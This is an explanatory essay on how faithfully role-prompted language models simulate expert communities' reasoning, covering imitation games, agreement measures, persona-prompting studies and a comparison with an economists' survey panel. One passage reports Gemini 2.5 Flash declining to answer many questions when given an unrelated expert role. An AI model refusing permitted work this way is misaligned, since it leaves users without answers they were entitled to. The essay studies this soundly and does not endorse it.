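# How Faithfully Language Models Simulate the Reasoning Standards of Expert Communities

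## What an expert community's standards are, and three ways to match them

People now often ask large language models, which are computer programs that produce text, to answer as specialists would. The usual method is a role prompt, an instruction that gives the model an identity, such as "you are an epidemiologist". A model given such an instruction is a simulated expert. People use simulated experts to review manuscripts and look for flaws in software, and some researchers use them in place of survey respondents, which is called silicon sampling.

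An expert community is a group of people who share a field's training, methods and ways of checking one another's claims. Its members know many of the same facts, and they also share evidentiary norms, which are rules or habits about what counts as evidence, how much it counts, and when someone may make a claim. Some of these norms are written down, like the formal schemes that medicine uses to grade evidence, but people learn many others on the job.

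### Norms in two fields

Suppose a study reports that users of a drug die less often than non-users. A stereotyped epidemiologist says "correlation is not causation", which is true of every observational study. A working epidemiologist asks when follow-up began and which patients were prescribed the drug, since doctors may have withheld it from the frailest.

The question about follow-up can decide whether a study's result is sound. *Immortal person time bias* (2026) describes a design in which patients enter the study on the day of diagnosis and count as treated if they took the drug for at least six months at any point. To join the treated group, a patient must survive long enough to start the drug and then six more months, a period epidemiologists call immortal time. Suppose half of 1,000 patients start the drug at diagnosis, and it does nothing. In the first six months, 50 patients die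 in each half, and all 100 count as untreated because none completed six months on the drug. That leaves 450 treated patients and 550 untreated ones. If a tenth of the survivors in each group die later, the death rate is 10% in the treated group and 26% in the untreated group, so a useless drug appears to save lives.

A working security engineer who receives a report of a flaw asks whether an attacker can reach the faulty code and whether someone else can reproduce the failure by following the reported steps. The stereotyped expert instead recites best practices, such as checking all inputs, installing updates and limiting permissions. A serious-looking error in a function that outside input never reaches may deserve a fix without being an emergency. Security engineers can rely on reproduction because rerunning an attack may take an afternoon. Epidemiologists can't repeat the same years with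 the same patients, so they judge a study more by how it was set up.

The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina described this sort of difference as one between epistemic cultures, which she defined as "cultures that create and warrant knowledge" (quoted in Kruse and Silvast, *Alignment Work and Epistemic Cultures*). She wrote about the idea in a 1991 article and a 1999 book, drawing on her observations of particle physicists and molecular biologists at work. Knorr Cetina's *The Care of the Self and Blind Variation* describes physicists who spent more time on understanding their own detector than on anything to do with data. In early 1991 they had about 45 competing descriptions of how matter is distributed inside a proton and no way of telling which was right, so they ran their calculation with as many as they could and reported the spread between the results as an uncertainty.

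The molecular biologists, by contrast, varied the procedure when a reaction failed and kept whatever worked, without first studying why the earlier attempt had failed. They worked this way because a biologist whose DNA carrier produces the wrong protein has to build the carrier again, whereas physicists can correct for a known flaw in a detector by calculation. In *Epistemic Cultures*, Knorr Cetina takes such contrasts as evidence that there is no single scientific method shared by all fields. Her fieldwork is more than thirty years old and the details have surely changed, but if she is even roughly right, an instruction to "reason like a scientist" does not specify any particular set of standards.

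### Talking like an expert and working like one

A person can acquire quite a lot of such a culture through talk alone, according to the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans. *Expertise Revisited I* (2015) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to speak its language well enough to make sound technical judgments. A person gains interactional expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation. Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects rely on it whenever they judge work they could not do themselves.

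The strongest version of their claim, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that the best interactional expert would be indistinguishable from a full practitioner in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans offer this as a conjecture and admit they did not really believe it when they began testing it on people blind from an early age. Those people turned out to be surprisingly good at passing as sighted. If the hypothesis holds, a language model's fluent technical talk can reflect real understanding, but no conversation with the model will show whether it could do the job.

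They used a test called the imitation game. In Alan Turing's original version, proposed in 1950, a judge tries to tell a person from a machine through written messages. In Collins's version, experts question a hidden respondent who may be an outsider to their field. Collins took the test himself. He had followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves (tiny ripples in space) since 1972, but he could not do their calculations or help build their apparatus. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), one physicist put seven technical questions to him and to another physicist. Nine more physicists then read the anonymous answers. Seven could not tell who was who, and two took Collins for the physicist.

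In 2015 he repeated the exercise with eight new questions and a wider range of people. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Marks from gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from other social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists in the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 |
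| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 |

There were only two to four markers per column, so small gaps mean little. But the physicists clearly separated insiders from outsiders, while the social scientists with no link to the field gave everybody about the same mark. A pass is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who judged it. The astronomers worked down the corridor from the specialists but scored hardly better than the social scientists, which suggests that "you are a physicist" describes a far wider group than the one whose standards are at stake.

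Passing as a specialist in front of real ones is good evidence that someone understands a field well enough to discuss it, but the rules of Collins's first game limit even that evidence. Collins and Evans explain that the organisers banned mathematical questions, edited out obvious signs of personal style and had the judges concentrate on substance. Collins passed even though he could not do the calculations.

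Language models now pass some versions of the game as well. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran 36 games in Finnish in which ChatGPT 5.2 posed as an ordinary human participant, using a role prompt that the model itself had written. Seventeen judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. This result is consistent with guessing, but with so few games it is also consistent with a modest ability to tell the two apart. When judges relied on language, they were wrong more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier game among rock climbers, in which a model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

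### Answer match, spread match and procedure match

A judge in an imitation game sees finished answers. To find out whether a simulated expert applies a community's standards, it helps to separate three kinds of success:

- **Answer match:** the model gives the answer that most experts give. On a panel, the answer chosen most often is the modal answer.
- **Spread match:** a set of simulated experts disagrees as much as real experts do, and about the same things.
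- **Procedure match:** the model's answer depends on the same evidence and rules as the experts' answer.

Suppose 100 epidemiologists read the drug study. Seventy reject the claim that the drug saves lives, and 30 find it plausible, mostly because they think the effect is too large for the bias to explain. Suppose we also give a model the same study 100 times with the role prompt. It rejects the claim 97 times, remarking that correlation is not causation, and accepts it three times for no consistent reason. The most common answer is the same, so the model has achieved answer match. But it has missed the spread, because it gives the minority answer far less often than the experts do and without their main argument for it.

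Checking the procedure requires changing the evidence. For example, someone could rewrite the study so that a lottery decides who gets the drug and follow-up starts for everyone on the day of the draw. Most of the epidemiologists who rejected the claim would then reconsider, since the rewrite removes their objections. If the model rejects the new study with the same remark, its verdict on the old one never depended on who got the drug or when follow-up began, which its original answer alone could not have shown.

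The numbers in that example are invented, but a real case from physics shares some of its features. Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, had two physicists mark GPT-5.1's answers to questions about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The marks ranged from 6 to 10 out of 10. In a separate exercise, they told a set of models that LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses, and asked for a write-up fit for a physics journal. A neutron star cannot be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but only one or two of the models pointed this out. None pointed out that LIGO could not have identified such a heavy system, because the frequency of its signal would be too low.

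This evidence is weaker than it looks because the prompt asked for a write-up without asking for a check of the premise, the account of the exercise does not name the models, and nobody gave physicists the same request for comparison. It does suggest that a model may skip a check unless asked to make it, even where a specialist would do so out of habit.

### How a model learns, and what text leaves out

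Training is part of the reason a model might pick up a field's answers more readily than its habits. The model first repeatedly predicts the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction the training process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the right continuation more likely. Then, in post-training, developers show the model examples of good answers, have people or other programs rate its output, and use the ratings to shape it into an assistant. To write a reply, the finished model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, draws one, adds it, and repeats.

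In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue from this that plausible wording takes the place of judgment in such a system, because nothing inside it distinguishes true continuations from false ones. The essay presents no new data, and its argument moves too quickly from how a model is trained to what it has learned. Reliably predicting the last line of a calculation may require something much like doing the calculation. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given verdict rests on evidence.

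Training on published text favours what people publish. A paper reports the final design, the result and the conclusion. It seldom mentions the designs the team dropped or the colleague whose results everyone quietly discounts. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of the TEA laser, an early high-voltage gas laser. Scientists who built one from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. Those who had spent time with a successful group copied its custom of mounting the capacitor upside down, just above the electrode, which kept a crucial wire short. The explanation became widely known and appeared in writing only later.

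Decisions about what to ignore are even harder to find in print. Collins once sent gravitational-wave physicists a professionally written paper that attacked the principle of their detectors, and asked whether they would follow it up. From their replies and his own knowledge of the field, he put together eight reasons why they would not, among them that they had never heard of the author or the journal, that the same few people kept citing one another, and that something about the style was off. Collins and Thorne point out that almost none of this exists as a rule that one could look up. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that, as far as Collins could discover, nobody else in the field had read, because Weber had lost so much credibility. Yet nearly twenty years later, the paper passed the automated screening of physicists' main preprint server.

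However, models may still be able to learn unwritten standards from transcripts of experts' conversations. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models extracted working knowledge from such conversations, and that this material improved later answers and helped novices more than the experts' own statements of what they knew. The paper studied knowledge transfer within organisations, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a research community. But the result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from which text a model gets to see.

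### Putting numbers on agreement

Surveys of experts often use a Likert scale, a set of ordered options such as 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Averages on these scales can hide disagreement, because a panel split evenly between 1 and 5 has the same mean, 3, as a panel in which everyone is neutral.

A model can also give different answers to the same question on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. At a low temperature the model almost always picks the most probable next word, and at a higher one it picks less probable words more often. Raising the temperature will usually make a simulated panel more varied, but not necessarily more realistic. Epidemiologists disagree for reasons (one of them may have seen a particular bias ruin a study), and random sampling has no tendency to produce disagreement on the same points.

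Calibration is how well stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If someone is 80% confident in each of 100 answers, about 80 should be correct. People are not reliably well calibrated either. In the Finnish imitation game, judges who looked for signs of a personal self, such as memories and feelings, were less confident than other judges, even though their identifications were right more often than wrong with this approach.

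Raw agreement has a weakness of its own, which is that two raters can agree often by luck. Suppose an epidemiologist and a model each label about 82% of studies "weak" and the rest "strong". Even if they labelled at random in those proportions, they would agree on roughly 70% of studies. The statistic called kappa subtracts this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

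If the two actually agree on 80% of studies, kappa is (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so 80% agreement here is only a third of the way from chance to perfect. Human raters can score low too. When Segersven and Henttonen independently sorted 178 exchanges by the kind of clue the judge had used, they disagreed on 39%, and their kappa was 0.46. A model that reached 0.46 against either of them would agree with that rater as well as the other did.

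### Experts as a benchmark

All of these measures treat the experts as the benchmark, but experts disagree, change their minds and are sometimes wrong. For example, there was no single expert answer for a model to match in the particle physicists' 45 descriptions of the proton.

One question in Collins's 2015 game asked what a future detector would gain from being underground. Collins was sure that his answer was right and the physicists' was wrong. After much inquiry, he found that his answer had been correct a decade earlier, when wind-driven changes in air density seemed to be the main source of disturbance. Physicists had since come to see tiny ripples in the ground as the main source, and he had missed the shift. A model that learned mostly from older papers could fail in the same way, by faithfully reproducing what experts used to think.

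Experts also overlook things. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to judge a model's answers to questions about their own papers. In one case, a specialist saw that the answer had muddled the order of a series of equipment tests, while a model developer had noted only that it lacked detail. Ideally, a simulated expert would reproduce this sort of judgment. But when they gave ten more scientists a structured list of error types, the list appeared to help them notice invented content and faulty citations they had missed on their own.

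Fidelity to experts and correctness are different goals. A model that catches a false citation most specialists would overlook is more correct than they are, but less faithful to them. A model needs to reproduce experts' blind spots as well as their insights to predict how a committee will receive a grant proposal, but not to determine whether a drug works. Choosing between the two goals is hardest on questions nobody has answered yet, where expert opinion is the only benchmark available. If a model disagrees with the experts there, its agreement score will be the same whether it made a mistake or noticed something they missed.

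## What a role prompt changes in a model's answers

A language model chooses each word based on all the text before it, and a role prompt is part of that text. The role prompt is usually in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's question, and it stays there throughout the reply.

Suppose a model is given a study in which users of a drug die less often than non-users. If the prompt begins with "you are an epidemiologist", words that often appear near "epidemiologist" in the training text, such as "cohort" and "confounding", become more probable. Once the model has written "confounding", that word becomes part of the text it is continuing and makes further sentences about confounding more probable. The answer's layout and degree of caution change along with its vocabulary, because epidemiologists' writing differs from other writing in all these ways.

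The instruction contains no facts about epidemiology and doesn't change the model's weights. The model could in principle write the same things about immortal time without the role. The instruction also doesn't name a specific check. The model may ask when follow-up began, because epidemiologists ask this in print, but it can also write a fluent paragraph about confounding without ever comparing the dates. Asking it directly to compare the dates would probably help more, whatever the role.

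In *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026) measured how a role prompt changes the activations of two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. The researchers recorded them while the model answered 90 questions in a role, then subtracted the activations recorded under the default prompt to isolate the role prompt's contribution. This contribution pointed in nearly the same direction every time they repeated the procedure, and it differed clearly even between a mergers lawyer and a professor of corporate law, which shows that the models' activations reflect the assigned role.

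However, between 36% and 84% of each role's contribution (measured by squared length) lay along a direction that all six roles shared, so part of a role prompt's effect is much the same whichever profession it names. On Qwen, a model judge found the role fully expressed in 80% of answers to questions from the role's field, but in about 26% of answers to other questions. Over 30 turns of conversation, the average rating fell from 2.37 to 2.19 out of 3. These ratings measure how distinctly an answer fits the role, not whether it is correct. The prompts also described how each professional reasons, so a bare "you are a lawyer" may well have less effect.

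### Early claims and early doubts

The best-known early claim that expert roles improve answers came from *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which had GPT-3.5 write a detailed portrait of the ideal expert for each question and then answer as that expert. GPT-4, judging 500 questions, preferred the expert answer 48.5% of the time and the plain answer 23%. But the expert answers were longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and model judges tend to favour length. The portraits also contained subject matter. The one for "describe the structure of an atom" already mentioned protons, neutrons, and electrons orbiting a nucleus in shells, which is most of the answer. When Xu and colleagues replaced the portrait with one fixed sentence about being an expert, the answers averaged about 109 words, almost the same as the plain ones.

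Kong and colleagues reported in the same year that role-play prompts improved reasoning. One of their roles, described in *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), was a coin for a task about coin flips, though a coin has no obvious expertise to contribute.

Doubts followed within months. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles on 2,410 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects. Across models from the FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families, no role significantly improved accuracy over a prompt without one. Picking the best role for each question afterwards raised accuracy a lot, but methods for picking it in advance often did no better than picking at random. I would not read much into the gain from picking afterwards, since with 162 attempts at a multiple-choice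 question, some role will usually land on the right option by luck.

Attempts to repeat the early successes went poorly. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) found that *ExpertPrompting*'s method produced an average gain of about 1% on reasoning tests, which was too small to distinguish from chance. Still, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, found that roles do affect answers. In all seven models they tested, switching between 162 roles changed the answers more than switching between 30 rewordings of "a helpful assistant" did.

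### Questions with one right answer

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice that includes giving a model a role. In December 2025, *Playing Pretend*, by Basil, Shapiro and colleagues at the Wharton School, tested whether this makes answers more accurate, using two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. The first, GPQA Diamond, has 198 questions in physics, chemistry and biology. People with a PhD in the right field score about 65% on it, and skilled outsiders with web access score 34%. The second set was 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, which offers ten options per question.

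Six models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Some prompts gave the model the role of a world-class expert in the question's field, a neighbouring field or an unrelated one. Others gave it the role of a layperson, a young child or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's accuracy, even when the expertise matched the question. The only significant gain came from the young child role, which added about 10 percentage points on Gemini 2.5 Flash and is probably a quirk of that model. On MMLU-Pro, expert roles brought no significant gain on five of the six models, and there were nine significant drops. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved modestly with all five expert roles, including by about 9 points with the engineer role. The low-knowledge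 roles often lowered accuracy, and all three did so for o4-mini on GPQA Diamond. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was given a role from the wrong field, it declined to answer in more than 10 of 25 attempts on average, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise.

A role can easily make a model answer as if it had less knowledge, but it rarely makes the answers more accurate. The comparison was a little unfair to the expert roles, because the standard prompt already told the model it was "a very intelligent assistant". All six models are also old now. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, that roles matter less today than people assumed when language models first came out, at least for factual work. He still finds them very useful for shaping the type of response.

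Luz de Araujo and Röttger's team found somewhat more favourable results with nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. The expert role helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of 27 tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. Each step towards a more specialised expert, say from mathematics to abstract algebra, added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Irrelevant details sometimes had a much larger effect. Giving the model a name or a favourite colour, which wouldn't affect a real expert's accuracy, lowered its accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The team scored each task by the worst of a dozen names or six colours, which makes large drops easier to find.

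### Depth, clarity and the split by task

Exam questions leave little room for style, but *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied open-ended answers, using 1,140 questions and 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered the questions with no role, with a general instruction such as "you are an expert economist", and with fuller role descriptions that a program selected to suit the question. In the best selection method, a search produced a shortlist of roles and Gemini Flash chose from it. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5 without being shown which prompt had produced them.

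| Prompt | Accuracy | Expertise depth | Clarity | Average of six scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Best selection method | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the gain in depth and the loss in clarity nearly cancel out. The role prompt helped slightly on requests for advice, such as whether to worry about three days of chest pain, where a good answer includes careful warnings. It hurt on requests for explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation.

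Another model judged the depth of the answers. The selected roles produced longer answers with more caveats and specialist terms, which a judge may mistake for expertise. Xiao and colleagues wrote the role descriptions to encourage professional terminology, so jargon may explain some of both the added depth and the lost clarity. Accuracy stayed flat, so there is little sign that the role-prompted model was drawing on better knowledge.

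In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) propose a reason why role prompts help on some tasks and hurt on others. A model learns facts mostly in the first stage of training, when it learns to predict text, while it learns tone, format and refusal of harmful requests in post-training. They argue that a role prompt pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. They tested six fairly small open models, including Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

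Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a very short expert role and to 66.3% with a long one. On a set of open-ended tasks that a model judge scored out of 10, expert roles raised the score for extracting information by 0.65 and lowered the score for coding by the same amount. A "safety monitor" role raised the share of attempts to trick the model into harmful answers that it refused, from 53.2% to 70.9% on one test. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice. As a mathematics expert it added 3 and 6 and announced that there were nine outcomes below 3. (There is one.)

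The results only partly fit the explanation. Hu and colleagues count reasoning without examples among the abilities from the first stage, yet the reasoning score rose by 0.40. Some of the lost accuracy may also have a cause other than lost knowledge. With expert roles, Llama-3.1-8B's score on the social science questions in MMLU fell from 77.3% to 21.8%. Blind guessing among four options would give 25%, so the prompt probably disrupted the way the model gave its answers. Hu and colleagues did not test large models, so it is unclear how far the pattern extends to them.

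Their remedy, a training method called PRISM, makes the role's influence selective:

1. The model writes questions for each of 12 roles and answers them with and without the role.
2. It compares each pair of answers twice, in both orders, and keeps the role's answer only if it wins both times.
3. A small add-on to the model learns to produce the winning answers without any role prompt, and a switch learns when to turn the add-on on.

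On Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for about 6% of MMLU questions and roughly three quarters of the safety tests. MMLU accuracy did not change, and the overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5. But because the model itself judges which answers are better, PRISM can spread only expert habits that the model already rates as better.

### Measuring caricature

A simulated expert can also fail by overdoing the role. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) offers a way to measure this. It defines a simulation as a caricature if a reader could tell it apart from a default answer and it exaggerates the role's defining traits at the expense of the topic.

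To apply their method to an epidemiologist, one would collect 100 comments by "an epidemiologist" on the drug study, 100 by "a person" on the same study, and 100 by an epidemiologist with no topic given. The first step is to train a simple classifier to separate the first two sets. If it does no better than a coin toss, the role has made no detectable difference and there is no caricature. Otherwise, the second step is to find the words that distinguish the epidemiologist with no topic from the person discussing the study. These words define a line with the topic at one end and the role at the other, and a program measures where each set of comments falls on it:

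exaggeration = (role on topic − person on topic) / (role without topic − person on topic)

Suppose the person's comments on the study score −0.2, the epidemiologist's comments on the study score 0.2, and the epidemiologist's comments without a topic score 0.6. The first two scores differ by 0.4 and the first and third by 0.8, so the exaggeration is 0.4 / 0.8, or 0.5. An exaggeration of 0 means the epidemiologist's comments stick to the study as closely as the person's do, and 1 means they score the same as comments written without a topic.

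Cheng and colleagues applied this measure to GPT-4 with 15 demographic roles, such as "a conservative" or "a nonbinary person". Broad topics such as health produced much more caricature than specific ones. If the same holds for occupations, a model given a detailed study to discuss should use stock phrases less often than one asked for "an epidemiologist's view" of drug safety. The measure misses some stereotypes. Simulated women scored low for caricature, even though one, given no topic, wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner.

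This measure would need a change before it could work well for experts. A good epidemiologist's comments should differ from a layperson's, and the measure would probably count "confounding" as a word typical of the role even when the study really is confounded. Comments by real epidemiologists on the same study would be a better reference point than comments by "a person".

Recent tests of occupational roles cover only part of this. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports that when models invented workers in 41 occupations, they exaggerated existing gender imbalances and included almost no Black workers in most jobs. This shows stereotyping about who does a job, but it is little evidence of how that person would weigh evidence. *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA* (2025) tested roles based on a theory that links personality types to occupations. Even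 with the "investigative" role, which should suit domain-specific questions best under that theory, models answered less accurately than with no role.

### When the task leaves the framework open

Defenders of role prompts can reasonably reply to the exam results that many real requests are more open than a physics question. A physics question already makes clear what counts as an answer, so the role doesn't need to specify it. Asked whether a city should ban wood stoves, an epidemiologist might start from hospital admissions and an economist from the cost of other heating. The model may be capable of both approaches, and the role indicates which one the user wants.

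The best evidence on what a role prompt changes comes from Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They took real user requests that assigned a role and made a matching version of each without the role. A model judge scored both answers against the same checklist, which it had drawn up from the version without the role. With the role, expertise depth, which included attention to trade-offs and unusual cases, rose by 18 to 20 percentage points on four Qwen3.5 models, 11 on Gemini 3 Flash and 8 on GPT-5.4. It barely changed on Llama-3.3-70B or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The overall gain remained after the researchers controlled for answer length, and three human raters agreed well with the judge about depth.

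In one case, a user wanted a framework and code for detecting and preventing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. Without a role, the model described a generic prediction program. When the prompt included the words "as a data scientist", the model also dealt with the rarity of sepsis in the data and added a way to show doctors why the program had flagged a patient. It also warned that large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can cause swelling in an injured brain. The first two additions fit the role of a data scientist, but the third belongs to intensive care medicine, so the role seems to have made the answer more thorough in general as well as more like a data scientist's.

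In every model, the role prompt lowered the share of answers that followed all the explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a ban on a word, by 17 to 30 percentage points. Longer answers in a role also cited more statistics and institutions without support, which made them a poor imitation of an expert's answers. Whether the role made answers more correct depended on which model judged them.

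In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) show how a role can bring the wrong framework. They asked five medical models (four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, plus MedGemma-27B) to decide whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. Giving the models the role of emergency physician or nurse raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 on primary care cases. The medical roles also made models up to 21 points more likely to call a case an emergency. Much of this pattern could arise because the models called cases emergencies more readily, even if they got no better at telling sick patients from well ones.

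Emergency physicians have reason to err on the side of caution, so the role's effect may reflect a real norm of their field. But adding "cautious" or "bold" to the role did not reliably make the models more or less cautious. The cautious version of the largest HuatuoGPT model declared more emergencies than the bold one, while the reverse was true for MedGemma. The three clinicians who compared the models' written reasoning had low confidence in 96% of their judgments about its quality. Abdullahi and colleagues did not give the routine cases to real emergency physicians, who might have adjusted to the milder symptoms or made the same mistakes.

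## Simulated expert panels compared with real ones

Researchers first used silicon sampling to imitate the general public. Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the name in 2023, in *Out of One, Many*. They wrote short backstories for thousands of real participants in American surveys, using details such as age, race and politics, and had GPT-3 answer as each person. The backstories make the sample varied, since the model might answer once as a retired Republican and again as a young Democrat. The researchers then compared the full set of answers with those of the real participants. Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, made a similar case for economics, where an experimenter can give simulated people money, information and preferences and observe their choices.

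The strongest general result comes from *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar and colleagues, Nature, 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments with 119,330 American participants. In a typical experiment, some people read a message about a topic such as vaccines and others don't, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers. GPT-4 answered as a representative sample of Americans in each group, and the researchers subtracted one simulated average from the other. Across 469 effects, the predictions correlated strongly with the real results and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects. The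 correlation stayed high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memory can't explain it.

The predicted effects were too large, though, by a factor of about two according to economist Steve Bickley's commentary on the paper. Correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is still perfect.

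Newer models may have less of this problem. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) had models forecast 889 effects from 39 papers whose results came out after the models' knowledge cutoffs. The best model's median error was 0.054 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual outcomes vary), and the forecasts were substantially better than always guessing zero or the average effect.

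All of this concerns averages, and a simulated sample can get an average difference right while misrepresenting the people it simulates. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center study, found that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins", models set up to imitate particular individuals, do not yet reproduce those individuals' views. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call silicon sampling unreliable and study ways to supplement human data with model predictions instead.

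Simulating experts could be easier than simulating the public, because experts publish their opinions at length and a model has plenty to learn from. It could also be harder, because a backstory giving age and political party does little to explain why one economist distrusts a particular kind of study and another doesn't.

### Matching the economists' most common answer

The largest comparison with real experts uses a panel run by the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which regularly asks prominent academic economists whether they agree with statements about trade, taxes, finance and other policy questions. Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, collected 45,983 responses by 179 economists to 885 propositions, dating from 2011 to January 2026. They then put the same propositions to 15 models, three from each of five developers:

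- OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2
- Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro
- Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6
- xAI's Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1
- DeepSeek's R1, V3 and Reasoner

The prompt began "You are an expert academic economist". Each model had to choose one of five answers, from "Strongly Agree" to "Strongly Disagree", explain its choice in one or two sentences, and give a confidence score from 1 to 10. The temperature was 0, so each model gave its most probable answer.

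Gemini 3.0 Flash matched the economists' modal answer most often, on 64.6% of propositions, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63.6%. Grok 4.1 came last at 45.2%. Most misses were small. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was within one step of the modal answer 96.6% of the time. This is a lenient test, because "Agree" is within one step of three of the five options.

The 64.6% score needs to be compared with what a real economist would get. Individual members of the panel gave their own panel's modal answer only 52.4% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models beat that. The 52.4% reflects how divided the panel is, because if about half the members choose the most popular answer, the average member matches it about half the time. Beating it therefore doesn't make the models better economists than the panel. A perfect copy of a randomly chosen member would score around 52%, and a program that had looked up the results would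 score 100%. Gemini's score makes it more a summariser of consensus than a typical member, which is useful to a journalist asking what economists think but less useful to someone who wants a second opinion.

The models also answered "Agree" much more often than the economists did, at 59.9% against 33.3%. Part of this gap arises because the economists could abstain or say they had no opinion, as they did in 17.9% of their responses, while the models had to choose one of the five answers. The middle column below removes the abstentions and rescales the rest to 100%.

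| Answer | Economists, all responses | Economists who gave an opinion | Average of 15 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly Agree | 13.1% | 16.0% | 0.1% |
| Agree | 33.3% | 40.6% | 59.9% |
| Uncertain | 21.0% | 25.6% | 12.5% |
| Disagree | 11.6% | 14.1% | 24.8% |
| Strongly Disagree | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| No opinion or abstained | 17.9% | – | – |

The gap in "Agree" shrinks from about 27 points to 19. It nearly disappears if we combine agreement and strong agreement, which total 57% for economists with an opinion and 60% for the models. The models still almost never agreed strongly, called themselves uncertain half as often as the economists, and disagreed more, mainly because of the xAI and DeepSeek models.

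Experts also have norms about when to make a claim. A trade economist, for example, might decline to answer a question about bank regulation. The prompt gave the models no option to abstain, so the study can't show whether they would have.

### Contested questions and questions the model can't have seen

The models matched the economists' answers less often when the economists disagreed. In some of the most contested groups of questions, mostly in finance and macroeconomics, the match rate fell below 40% while the models' confidence stayed high. Match rates were also lower on post-2019 propositions, but when Gürdal and Torul controlled for disagreement and uncertainty among the economists, the time trend shrank by about 74% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. They conclude that the models fail on contested questions rather than on recent ones.

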